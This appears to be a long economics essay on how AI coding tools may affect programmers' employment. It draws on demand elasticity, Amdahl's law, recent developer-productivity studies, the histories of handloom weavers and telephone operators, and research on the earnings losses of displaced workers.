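The elasticity can change as a product gets cheaper. Bessen studied this in American cotton cloth, steel and car manufacturing, where employment grew for decades alongside productivity and then shrank. In the nineteenth century, cotton workers became almost 30 times as productive, but Americans consumed 100 times as much cotton cloth, so making it took more than three times as much labour. Later, productivity rose faster than demand. Between 1958 and 2011, the number of production workers fell from over 300,000 to 16,000 in woven cotton and synthetic cloth, and from over 500,000 to 100,000 in steel. Imports took some of these jobs, especially from the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

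He estimates that the elasticity of demand for cotton cloth fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995. For steel it fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007.

His explanation is that people have many possible uses for a product and value some much more than others. When cloth is expensive, they buy a first set of clothes but no curtains. A price cut then makes many new uses worthwhile. Once cloth is cheap enough that people have both clothes and curtains, a further cut adds little demand.

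The same logic can apply to software, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose customers have ideas for 100 programs, with values to them spread evenly between zero and $100,000, and they order every program worth more than its price. The only cost is programmers, at $100,000 each per year.

| Price of a program | Programs ordered | Programmer-years of work |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 20 | 16 |
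| $40,000 | 60 | 24 |
| $20,000 | 80 | 16 |
| $10,000 | 90 | 9 |

Productivity doubles at each step. The first doubling increases the number of jobs by half, the second brings it back to where it started, and the third cuts it by almost half. Jobs decline after the first doubling because customers run out of valuable ideas for software, not because the technology changes.

Bessen estimated these elasticities by fitting a curve of this general kind to long-run data, rather than by observing how buyers responded to individual price changes. The curve fits very closely, but a flexible curve can fit a few smooth historical trends quite easily. A better test is whether the idea holds elsewhere. If demand for manufactured goods is nearer saturation than demand for services, computers should have reduced employment more in manufacturing than in other industries. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2017)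 found this pattern for 1984 to 2007. Greater computer use was associated with job losses in manufacturing industries and small job gains in other industries.

### Where does software stand?

Cheaper code will create programming jobs if software is at the stage cotton had reached in 1810, but destroy them if it is at the stage cotton had reached by 1995. Narayanan and Kapoor call software highly price elastic but give no estimate. Crane and Soto leave the question open, but consider elastic demand more likely in the long run, once businesses have had time to develop new products. A trustworthy estimate would be hard to get because much software has no market price, since firms write it for themselves or give it away, and because today's software does far more than the software of twenty years ago.

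Some economists instead infer a high elasticity from the growth of the occupation. Bessen's group at Boston University, the Technology & Policy Research Initiative (TPRI), argues that better tools have brought lower prices, better products and more developers. TPRI (2026) adds that new technology raises demand by making new products possible, an effect the simple calculation leaves out. In an accompanying post, *Why hasn't AI killed the software developer jobs?* (2026), the group counts over 400,000 additional developer jobs since ChatGPT's release.

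The number of developers and their productivity could both have risen even if demand is inelastic, because people also wanted more software when they bought smartphones and when shops and banks moved online. If productivity doubles and the elasticity is only 0.5, the productivity gain alone would reduce the number of programmers to 0.71 times its previous level. But if changes like these triple the amount of software people want at any given price, the number of programmers still doubles (3 × 0.71 ≈ 2.1). When those changes slow down, further gains in productivity would cut jobs. The slower growth in coders' employment since 2022 would fit this account, though it has other possible causes.

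Narayanan and Kapoor argue, more convincingly, that demand for software has no obvious ceiling. Farm employment collapsed when farming became productive because people can only eat so much. But the amount of software has grown a millionfold, by their account, and a modern car runs on about a hundred million lines of code. People now use AI to make small, single-use programs that were never worth a programmer's time before.

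For consumer software, though, there are signs that demand is limited, and apps that nobody uses can't pay developers' salaries for long. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, counted new apps in several large app stores. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps together attracted no more use in their first three months than those of earlier months had. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent.

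Users have only so many hours to spend on their phones, but a firm can automate one office process after another. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect more room for growth in business software, which the app stores don't cover. Business software matters more for programmers' jobs, and their prediction seems plausible, but it is still a guess about demand.

Evidence from firms that adopt AI is moderately encouraging. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* that AI reduced demand for workers in exposed occupations, but firms using it became more productive and needed more labour overall. The two effects roughly offset, so total employment changed little. The extra jobs may not have gone to people in the exposed occupations.

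High elasticity today also doesn't guarantee lasting job growth, because the price of software could fall quickly. The cotton market took more than a century to go from scarcity to saturation. Bessen expected elasticities to change slowly over the following 10 or 20 years, but warned that rapid cost cuts from AI could saturate markets and reverse the growth in jobs. A programmer who starts work during the boom could then be in mid-career when it ends.

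### The work that AI doesn't speed up

So far, g has stood for programmers' productivity across their whole job, but AI's largest gains are in writing code. Narayanan and Kapoor describe software development as a sandwich, in which people first decide what to build, then design and write the program, and finally deliver a product they have tested and can answer for. AI has reduced the work in the middle layer and left the outer two mostly unchanged.

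According to a 2019 paper they cite, developers spent between 9 and 61 percent of their time coding, depending on the study. If a share h of the work stays at its old speed and AI makes the rest s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose coding is 40 percent of the job and the rest can't be sped up. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, the whole job becomes 1.56 times as fast. If AI makes coding instant, the job becomes 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 times as fast, which is the limit. The limit is 1.10 if coding is 9 percent of the job, and 2.56 if it is 61 percent.

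A limit on productivity also limits the effect on jobs. With a productivity gain of 1.67, firms need 77 percent as many programmers as before if the elasticity of demand is 0.5, and 129 percent if it is 1.5. Even if customers bought no extra software, 60 percent of the jobs would remain. The limit protects programmers from larger job losses, but it also weakens the Jevons paradox, since software can't become very cheap while people still do most of the work.

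Narayanan and Kapoor think that even as AI improves, people will keep the outer layers of the work, which are deciding what to build and being accountable for it. Deciding what to build requires understanding the users, the market, the organisation's priorities and sometimes the law. Once AI can make a given decision, every competitor can use AI to make it too, so the advantage moves to harder decisions that people still make. Someone must also be accountable if the software fails, and nobody can sensibly take responsibility for a system they don't understand.

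Competition would give firms a reason to leave some decisions to people, but not to employ as many people to make them. If AI takes over nine decisions out of ten, a firm may well compete on the tenth with a much smaller team.

### More code, but how much more software?

Demirer and colleagues tested the bottleneck argument by following more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared people who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. After adopting all three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone), developers made 180 percent more commits, which are saved batches of related changes. Lines of code rose 17-fold. But developers worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases, the finished versions that users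 can install.

If the number of releases is the right measure of output, g is 1.3 rather than 2.8, and the effect on jobs is much smaller. At an elasticity of 0.5, firms would need 12 percent fewer programmers instead of 40 percent fewer. At an elasticity of 1.5, they would need 14 percent more instead of 67 percent more.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model of six stages, from lines of code to releases, in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with further work. They put the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the human effort of checking and assembling it. By their estimates, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by at most 59 percent, and would raise releases by only about 9 percent if nothing else changed.

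That model is a simplification fitted to the effects of autocomplete, which only helps with typing code. Agents raised output at the middle stages by far more than the model predicted, because they also do some of the work at those stages. The 30 percent figure for releases leaves out any contribution from agents that work alone, which the study could not measure. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have done so at the start of a busy period. Adopting Docker, a popular programming tool without AI, coincided with a lasting 23 percent rise in commits, so part of the 180 percent may have the same explanation.

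*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a single company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally checks before it goes into the product. The developers' average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

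He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, so AI may or may not have caused it. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The gain was about 44 percent in newer parts of the code, but in parts that dated from before 2022 it was 12 percent, too little to distinguish from zero. Many firms have mostly old code, and few give their staff unlimited AI as this one did, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

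The company evidently did not use the gain to shrink its programming staff. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while pull requests per developer doubled, so about one and a half times as many people must have been submitting code. Some of these people were managers, whose output rose more than any other group's. This is consistent with elastic demand, but equally consistent with a growing company that would have hired even more people without AI.

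AI also cost little compared with developers' pay. In April 2026 the company spent $856 per developer on Claude Code, its main AI tool. That is about 8 percent of the median American developer's monthly pay. If other firms can get similar results at that price, cost will do little to slow AI's spread.

### What if AI does the rest of the work too?

The bottleneck argument depends on people remaining necessary at the slow stages, and that can change. At the company in the study by He and colleagues, the number of pull requests grew twice as fast as the number of reviewers, and the company responded mainly by letting AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from 19 to 84 percent. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise.

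Reversals are a crude measure of quality, because they miss faults that take months to appear and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. Even so, human review was expected to be one of the bottlenecks, and this company eased it within a year. Developers elsewhere are still struggling with the load. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 developers, and 77.8 percent said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

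Demirer and colleagues also expect the gap between code and finished software to narrow as AI takes on later stages. To estimate the effect on jobs, suppose people still do a share h of the work and AI does the rest at a tenth of what people would cost. The price of software then falls to h + 0.1 × (1 − h) of its old level. If customers buy Q times as much software at that price, the number of programmers becomes h × Q times its old level.

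| Share of work left to people | Price of software | Programmers needed if elasticity is 1.5 | Programmers needed if elasticity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.64 | 1.17 | 0.75 |
| 30% | 0.37 | 1.33 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 1.21 | 0.23 |
| 5% | 0.15 | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 0% | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

If demand is elastic, automation adds programming jobs until people do a little under a quarter of the work, and after that it reduces them. The price of software can't fall below the cost of the AI, so purchases level off while the human share of the work keeps shrinking. Bessen accepts that elasticity no longer matters once that share reaches zero. The table also assumes that elasticity stays constant while the price falls by up to 90 percent. His own histories make that doubtful, so the decline in jobs would probably start earlier.

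Rising employment among programmers is weak evidence that their jobs are safe. We would expect it if AI can never do more than half of their work, but also if AI will eventually do all of it and demand for software is still elastic.

Current agents do some of the work at every stage of software development. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (Bhati, 2026) describes a process in which agents draft the specification, propose designs, write tests and repair faults in running software, while people state what they want, choose between designs and approve the release. The paper describes how firms can organise the work but does not measure how well the agents do it.

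*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) provides some direct evidence on repairs. It examined bug fixes that agents had submitted on GitHub and counted who made the further changes before each fix went into the product. On average, agents made 87 percent of these changes, and in about three-quarters of cases they made all of them. The sample had only 123 fixes, and a person may have told the agent what to change, so the study does not show that software can maintain itself.

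Other results support the sceptics. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of volunteers' sessions with coding agents, in which developers kept only 44 percent of the agents' code in what they saved. Code that agents wrote unchecked introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code written by people alone. Deciding what to build also still looks hard to automate, since METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that AI models designed for them. But these findings all describe ability at a particular time. The data of Demirer and colleagues and of He and colleagues end in the first half of 2026, and the models have improved considerably since.

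Narayanan and Kapoor's best argument is that society can choose to keep people accountable for software, through law and professional norms, even if AI no longer needs their help. They compare the engineer of the future to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. That would stop the human share of the work from reaching zero, but a crane operator does the work of many labourers. The number of jobs would depend on how much time the law or the customer requires a person to spend on each piece of software. If accountability requires only a signature, very few programmers will be needed to provide it. At the company in He and colleagues' study, people already approved about half of all pull requests without writing a comment.

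## What happened when earlier occupations were mechanised?

Machines have taken over large occupations before. Total employment has recovered each time, but the people who had held the jobs often did not recover. English handloom weavers and American telephone operators are two of the best-documented cases, and their outcomes were very different.

### The handloom weavers

Machines created a boom in hand weaving before the weavers' troubles began. British factories began to spin cotton by machine in the 1770s and expanded rapidly in the 1780s. Yarn became so cheap that women across England gave up spinning at home, and many farm labourers' families lost a second income. For decades, cottage workers paid by the piece wove the extra yarn on hand looms. By the early nineteenth century, one British man in ten wove cotton, according to *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2017).

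Weavers' pay rose with demand before the power loom arrived. Around 1770 a weaver earned about 70 percent of a building labourer's wage. Allen writes that weavers in their golden age earned two or three times as much as a labourer, but his own estimates imply that they averaged about 35 percent more than a building labourer from 1793 to 1817.

| Year | Share of cotton cloth woven by power | Handloom weavers | Power looms (rounded) |
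|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 0% | 37,000 | 0 |
| 1806 | 0% | 184,000 | hundreds |
| 1820 | 10% | 240,000 | 14,000 |
| 1832 | 55% | 227,000 | 100,000 |
| 1835 | 71% | 188,000 | 109,000 |
| 1845 | 95% | 60,000 | 225,000 |
| 1860 | 100% | 10,000 | 400,000 |

Hand weaving took about 40 years to die out after its peak, and weavers' pay fell well before their numbers did. Between 1820 and 1832, power looms captured more than half of the market. The number of hand weavers fell by only 5 percent in those years because the market nearly doubled, but their earnings collapsed. By the middle of the century, a building labourer earned three to four times as much as a hand weaver.

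The weavers undercut the machine for a generation by accepting lower pay, which kept them in work but in poverty. Employers of American programmers, by contrast, have so far hired fewer beginners and left base pay almost unchanged.

Allen argues that the weavers' high pay made the power loom worth inventing. The first commercially successful design, which William Horrocks patented in 1802, averaged 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, while a good hand weaver managed 65. It could compete because factories ran longer hours and employed women at lower pay, and because a new machine for preparing the yarn let one person mind two looms. A power loom needed only 33 passes a minute to break even at the price hand-woven cloth then fetched. If weavers had still earned 70 percent of a labourer's wage, cloth would have been cheaper and the loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute, a speed engineers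 didn't reach until around 1820.

These break-even speeds come from a cost model, but the history of Irish linen supports the argument. Power looms could weave linen after minor changes, yet Ulster's manufacturers kept using cheap hand weavers through the 1840s and bought machines only after the Famine had made labour scarce. Programmers' high salaries give AI companies a similar incentive to automate.

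### What the Luddites wanted

Many of the Luddites, who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, had worked with machines all their lives, although their name is now used for people who hate technology. The movement began among the stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire, whose knitting frames were a 200-year-old invention. They objected to employers who cut piece rates, hired people who had not served an apprenticeship and used wide frames to make shoddy stockings that damaged the trade's reputation. They often smashed only those employers' frames and left neighbouring employers' frames intact.

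In Yorkshire, skilled men called croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth, objected to the machines themselves and attacked the shearing frames that were replacing them. In Lancashire, crowds attacked power-loom mills in 1812 and burned one down. Power looms then wove only about 1 percent of cotton cloth, so they can't have caused much of the hardship of that year, when war had closed export markets and bread was expensive. But the attackers were right that the looms would cause hardship later.

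The government sent as many as 12,000 troops to the affected counties, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. The authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813, three of them for murdering a mill owner. Weavers also petitioned for a minimum wage, which the House of Commons rejected in 1808 and again in the 1830s. In 1813 and 1814 Parliament repealed the old laws that let magistrates set wages and required apprenticeships. In 1841, after most of the damage was done, a royal commission on the weavers reported that the state could do little for them.

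Parishes paid poor relief, but Parliament made its terms harsher in 1834. Buyers of cheap cloth gained from the power loom, but nobody used those gains to compensate the weavers. Most weavers could not vote, and unions were illegal until 1824, so the weavers had little power to demand a share.

### Engels' pause

Other British workers may also have waited a long time to benefit. Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich while workers stayed poor, and Allen (2009) named the period *Engels' pause* after him. By Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 percent. If wages had kept up with output, they would have been about 30 percent higher in 1840 (1.46 ÷ 1.12 ≈ 1.30). Real wages did not grow between 1800 and 1830. Between 1840 and 1900 they grew faster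 than output per worker, by 123 percent against 90 percent, which closed more than half of the gap.

The labour share fell from about 60 percent of national income in the late eighteenth century to about half in the middle of the nineteenth, while the share of profits more than doubled. Allen argues that profits rose because the new technology needed a great deal of capital, which was scarce. Capitalists invested much of these profits in more factories and machines. Once investment had caught up with the technology, additional capital raised the demand for workers, and wages grew. On this theory, the pause in wage growth was part of how industrialisation worked. A rival explanation is bad luck and bad policy, chiefly poor harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, all of which made food expensive.

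Historians dispute whether the pause happened. Gregory Clark estimates that wages grew faster and output more slowly than in Allen's figures, which would make workers the main winners of the Industrial Revolution. Allen finds neither estimate convincing. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf find that the pause largely disappears if one compares output with annual earnings and allows for changes in the length of the working year. By that measure, workers' incomes roughly kept up with output, but some of the increase came from working more days rather than from a share of the gains from machines.

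Crafts (2023), in *Slow real wage growth during the industrial revolution*, accepts that output per worker grew faster than the purchasing power of wages, but finds that labour's share of income changed little. Both can be true if the things workers buy become more expensive relative to the things they make. Suppose a mill hand produces 10 percent more cloth and gets 10 percent more pay, measured in cloth. The worker's share of the output is unchanged, but if the goods the worker buys have become 10 percent more expensive relative to cloth, the higher pay buys no more than before.

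Crafts also thinks wages grew slowly largely because productivity did. According to his figures, cited by ITIF (2020), a think tank that generally favours new technology, wages grew by 12 percent and output per worker by 16 percent between 1770 and 1820. That gap is much smaller than Allen's, though it covers different years. In *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021), he adds that even slow wage growth may have been a good result, given how fast the population was growing.

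The Industrial Revolution is a poor guide to a technology that raises productivity quickly if Crafts is right that there was too little growth to share. If Allen is right, it is a warning that average pay can lag behind output for more than half a century. Crafts and Allen disagree about averages, and the weavers did badly on either view.

Average wages also leave out what the new jobs were like. The Bank of England's *How does technological progress impact work*, a set of slides on the period, concludes that the real problem was the quality of jobs rather than their number. Many of the new jobs were in fast-growing towns such as Manchester, whose population tripled between 1801 and 1841. Even in the 1860s, life expectancy at birth was 33 years in large towns and 46.5 in the countryside.

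### The telephone operators

In 1920, operators connected most American telephone calls by plugging cables into a switchboard. Nearly all operators were women, most of them under 26, and the telephone company AT&T was the country's largest employer. About 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women were operators at any one time. AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940. Turnover was so high that perhaps 15 percent of the women born around 1900 did the job at some point.

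Dial telephones let callers make the connection themselves. AT&T's local companies switched over one exchange at a time, after two or three years of preparation, and the final change took a few minutes. Similar towns sometimes changed many years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial in December 1924, while Lowell, a mill town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939.

These differences in timing created a natural experiment, letting researchers compare towns that had switched to dial with similar towns that had not. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, dated the switches using AT&T's archives and thousands of newspaper articles. They then compared census data from 1910 to 1940 for 2,845 towns and cities with at most 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940. If the share of young women in work rose by three points in both groups,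 for example, the comparison would show no effect from dial. The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Larger places tended to switch earlier, so Feigenbaum and Gross adjusted for population. They also found that employment had followed similar trends in both groups before the switch.

After a town switched, the number of young women working there as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. But the next cohorts of young women were as likely to have jobs as before. Among those who worked, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share working as typists or secretaries by 0.5 points. Women in their early twenties often took secretarial jobs, which paid about the same as operator jobs. Teenagers more often became waitresses, for less money.

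The estimate of no change in employment is less precise than it sounds. By the usual statistical standard, the data don't quite rule out the possibility that every lost operator job left one more young woman without work. The wage data are weaker still, and are compatible with a rise or fall of 10 percent.

Telephone companies usually raised their rates when they installed dial, so cheaper calls don't explain the new jobs. Dial also saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone, which made it close to a pure case of so-so automation. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that the jobs came from employers finding new uses for the young women who were now available. Most of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had never employed a secretary before, such as a doctor hiring a stenographer to take notes on patients. They found no such pattern in restaurant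 work, though, and employment did fall after the switch in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest.

Most of this would not have been visible in national totals. The telephone industry employed about 135,000 operators in 1920 and 153,000 in 1940, because the network kept growing and long-distance calls still needed operators. But the number who were young, white, American-born women fell from about 92,000 to 42,000. The remaining calls were harder to handle, so companies kept experienced staff and hired fewer beginners. The recent American figures for coders look much the same, with more coders overall but fewer of the youngest.

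### What became of the women who lost their jobs

To learn what happened to the existing operators, Feigenbaum and Gross had to find the same women in two censuses ten years apart. Researchers usually match people by name, birthplace and year of birth, but this fails for most young women of the period because they changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross give the example of Daisy Fay in *The Great Gatsby*, who became Daisy Buchanan. A researcher who found her in the 1920 census and searched for Daisy Fay in 1930 would miss her or mistake another woman for her.

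Feigenbaum and Gross solved this problem with family trees. On the website FamilySearch, people build pages for their ancestors and attach historical records to them, and descendants usually know whom a great-grandmother married. If someone had attached both the 1920 and 1930 census records to a woman's page, the researchers could link the two. They traced more than 27,000 operators this way and compared them with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhoods.

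Women with family trees online are more likely to have had descendants, so they are not a random sample. Feigenbaum and Gross gave extra weight to the kinds of women the method tends to miss. They also found that women from towns that switched to dial were no more or less likely to appear in the sample, so the comparison between towns should be fairly sound.

Ten years later, operators whose towns had switched were about 4 percentage points less likely to be in work than they would otherwise have been. For those who had been over 25, the gap was about 7 points. These older women lost most because they were the most likely to have made the job a career. Those still working were in occupations that paid about 5 to 6 percent less, based on what women in each occupation typically earned in 1940. This measure doesn't include pay cuts within an occupation, such as a typist starting again at the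 bottom of the pay scale.

These average losses are modest, partly because many of the women would have left work to raise families anyway. In a government survey of 78 operators in two cities who had lost their jobs to dial, 18 were back with the telephone company a year later, 33 had work elsewhere, and 27 had neither. Many of those who found work had been unemployed for a time and now earned less.

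### Two centuries of forecasts

The English economist David Ricardo at first believed that machinery would benefit every class. In 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* to say he had been wrong. The MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) attributes his change of mind to the collapse of handloom weavers' pay, while Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) calls automation in textiles the likely reason.

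Ricardo's new argument was that a machine can be profitable for its owner and still reduce the fund that pays wages. In his example, a capitalist's workers produce £15,000 worth of food and other necessities a year. He keeps £2,000 as profit and spends £13,000 on the next year's wages. One year he has half of the workers build a machine, so the others produce £7,500 worth of necessities. He still takes £2,000 as profit, which leaves only £5,500 for wages, so he must dismiss more than half of his workers. Ricardo expected that later savings would eventually create new jobs. He opposed discouraging machinery because he thought that doing so would drive capital abroad.

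In 1930 John Maynard Keynes popularised the term "technological unemployment" in his essay *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*. He thought that people were finding ways to save labour faster than they found new uses for it, but called this a "temporary phase of maladjustment". He predicted that within a century living standards would be four to eight times as high and people might work 15 hours a week. Unemployment in the United States soon reached about 25 percent, which most economists blame on a collapse in spending rather than on machines. It fell to very low levels during the Second World War. Incomes have grown roughly as Keynes expected, but working hours have fallen much less than he predicted, because people mostly chose, or had to accept, more income instead of more leisure.

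The fear returned in the United States around 1960. President Kennedy said the major domestic challenge of the decade was to maintain full employment while automation was replacing workers. In 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Johnson a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution*, which warned that computers and automatic machines would soon need very little human labour and proposed a guaranteed income for everyone. A national commission replied in 1966 that unemployment was high mainly because demand had grown too slowly, although it agreed that automation cost particular people their jobs. It proposed public jobs and a minimum family income for those people.

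The commission was right about total employment. Unemployment fell from about 7 percent in 1961 to 3.5 percent in 1969, helped by tax cuts and spending on the Vietnam War, and the number of Americans with jobs has more than doubled since. But unemployment figures exclude people who have stopped looking for work. About 97 percent of American men aged 25 to 54 had a job or were looking for one in the early 1960s, compared with about 89 percent in recent years. Economists disagree about how much of that decline technology caused.

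The historical record supports the claim that economies find work for later generations, at least when demand is strong, but not that displaced workers themselves recover or that wages rise soon. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that automation raises wages only if it comes with new tasks that make workers more productive or with enough hiring in related industries. Even then, they say, workers need the power to claim a share of the gains.

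### How similar are programmers?

| | Handloom weavers | Telephone operators | Programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 40 years from peak to near extinction | Minutes in one town, almost 60 years nationwide | Unknown, but new AI models reach most firms at once |
| Pay beforehand | On average about a third above a building labourer's | Similar to a typist's | 2.7 times the median for all American occupations |
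| Age of those affected | All ages, with older people the last to leave | Beginners lost openings, older women lost careers | So far, mostly beginners |
| Location | Concentrated in Lancashire and a few other districts | Every town | Clustered in certain cities, though many can work remotely |
| Other work | Factory jobs, mostly for women at lower pay | Growing numbers of office and restaurant jobs | Many office jobs that AI also affects |

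Feigenbaum and Gross point out that dial replaced telephone operators more abruptly than automation is likely to eliminate most occupations now at risk. But telephone companies had years of notice and high staff turnover. If 40 percent of operators quit each year and everyone was equally likely to quit, a company that stopped hiring three years before the change would have had only 22 percent of its staff left to dismiss or move (0.6³ ≈ 0.22). With turnover of 10 percent, it would have had 73 percent. The operators who suffered most were those who had not planned to leave, and many experienced programmers do not plan to leave either.

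Programmers look more like the weavers than the operators in how much pay they could lose. An operator who became a typist lost little because the two jobs paid about the same. A developer on $135,980 who takes a job at the national median loses more than 60 percent of their salary. But programmers are likely to have more savings than the weavers had, and more education that other employers value, so their standard of living probably won't fall as far.

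The operators also benefited from being geographically spread out. In 1920 they made up about 4 to 5 percent of white, American-born working women under 21 in places of every size, so no town had to absorb a great many at once. In weaving villages, almost everyone lost the same trade at once. Programmers are somewhere in between. A city like Seattle could suffer if its software firms cut jobs, because restaurants and builders there depend on what developers spend. But a programmer can apply for remote work in another state without moving.

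The biggest difference is in the other work available. American offices were hiring many typists and secretaries when dial service arrived, and dial switching could not do their work. The AI models that write code can also draft reports, answer customers and keep accounts. If AI took over programming alone, the economy should be able to absorb the job losses, since software developers hold only about 1 percent of American jobs and telephone operators were about 2 percent of working women. Absorbing them would be much harder if AI were automating related jobs at the same time.

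### Can a few recoveries establish a law?

Sceptics argue that history offers only a handful of major waves of automation, too few to prove that employment will recover from AI too, though optimists often treat them as proof. Suppose there have been five independent waves and employment recovered after each. Even if every wave had a 45 percent chance of causing permanent mass unemployment, five recoveries in a row would still happen about 5 percent of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). By the usual statistical standard, five recoveries therefore can't rule out a 45 percent risk per wave, and ten couldn't rule out a 25 percent risk.

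The calculation treats the waves as independent random events, which understates the optimists' case, because economists also know something about why employment recovered. When workers become available, employers have a reason to find uses for them, and Feigenbaum and Gross found signs of this across many separate towns. But the automation in all of those towns involved the same machine, so the finding is good evidence about narrow automation, and we can infer little from it about a technology that can do many kinds of work. Employment also fell in the cities where the Depression was worst, so recovery depended on economic conditions even in the 1930s.

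In each past recovery, people could do the new work better or more cheaply than the machines of the day, such as looms and telephone exchanges, which could not learn new tasks. A pessimist who says that AI is different needs to show that it will learn new tasks about as fast as employers invent them. In 1964, *The Triple Revolution* predicted that machines would soon do this, but it was wrong by at least 60 years.

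## What does displacement cost programmers, and how much of it can money replace?

In the best-known American study of mass layoffs, experienced workers who lost their jobs still earned about a quarter less five years later than they otherwise would have. Swedish workers whose occupations slowly shrank lost only 2 to 5 percent of their earnings on average. Programming has so far followed the Swedish pattern more closely, which protects people in mid-career but hurts those trying to start a career. Both kinds of displacement also cause harm beyond lost pay.

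### Sudden dismissal

In *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) compared the earnings of 6,435 displaced workers in Pennsylvania with those of people who kept their jobs. The displaced workers had worked for one employer for at least six years and left between 1980 and 1986 from firms that had shrunk by 30 percent or more.

Those who left at the end of 1981 had earned about $2,800 a year less than the stable workers in the late 1970s. By 1986 they earned about $8,000 less, so the estimated loss is the difference, about $5,200 a year. Only $2,100 of that was a fall in their own pay, and the rest was raises they would have had.

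Across the whole sample, the loss was 40 percent of earlier earnings in the first year and 27 percent in the fifth, with little sign of recovery after the third. If the loss lasted until retirement, it would be worth about $80,000 in 1987 dollars, or more than three years' pay. Time out of work accounted for at most a quarter of the lifetime loss, and the rest came from lower pay in new jobs.

| Workers who lost their jobs | Loss in the fifth year |
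|---|---|
| Steel and other primary metals | 40% |
| Professional, business and entertainment services | 14% |
| Finance, insurance and real estate | 3.5% |
| Pittsburgh in 1982, a weak job market | 34% |
| Philadelphia in 1985, a strong one | 19% |
| Factory workers who left manufacturing | 38% |
| Factory workers rehired in the same narrow industry | 17% |

Programmers are probably more like the service workers than the steelworkers, though the sample included only about 200 people from each of the two service groups. The last row suggests that even a developer who finds another development job may take a lasting pay cut. Workers with this much seniority made up only about 18 percent of Americans who lost jobs in such layoffs, so the average loss among all of them was probably smaller. But Jacobson and colleagues left out the quarter of leavers who never again had recorded earnings in the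 state. Counting them as earning nothing would have raised the estimated loss by about 15 percentage points.

Displaced German men fared somewhat better. Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining (2022) found in *The Costs of Job Displacement over the Business Cycle and Its Sources* that their earnings fell by almost 30 percent at first and were still about 15 percent lower after ten years. Losses roughly doubled in recessions. Unemployment insurance replaced only about 25 percent of the lost earnings, because it pays people while they are out of work but not when they return on a lower salary.

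Recent American figures cover a shorter period. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) reports that 3.3 million people lost a job between 2023 and 2025 after holding it for at least three years, and that 66 percent of them were working again in January 2026. Among those who had moved from one full-time job to another, 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from 62 percent two years earlier. The bureau's breakdown of old and new pay shows that more than a quarter had taken a pay cut of 20 percent or more.

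The Bureau doesn't report programmers separately, and results differ between the two industries that employ many of them. In information, which includes software publishers, 77 percent had found work. In professional and technical services, which include contract programming, 59 percent had, and 31 percent were unemployed. These figures also cover many other workers, such as film crews in information and lawyers in professional services.

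### Why the next job pays less

Some displaced workers lose pay because they leave an unusually generous employer. This explains most of the fall in wages in Germany but only 17 percent in Washington State, according to *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018). It could matter a lot for programmers at the richest technology companies. Someone who moves from Google to a hospital's IT department may take a large pay cut even though they have lost none of their skills.

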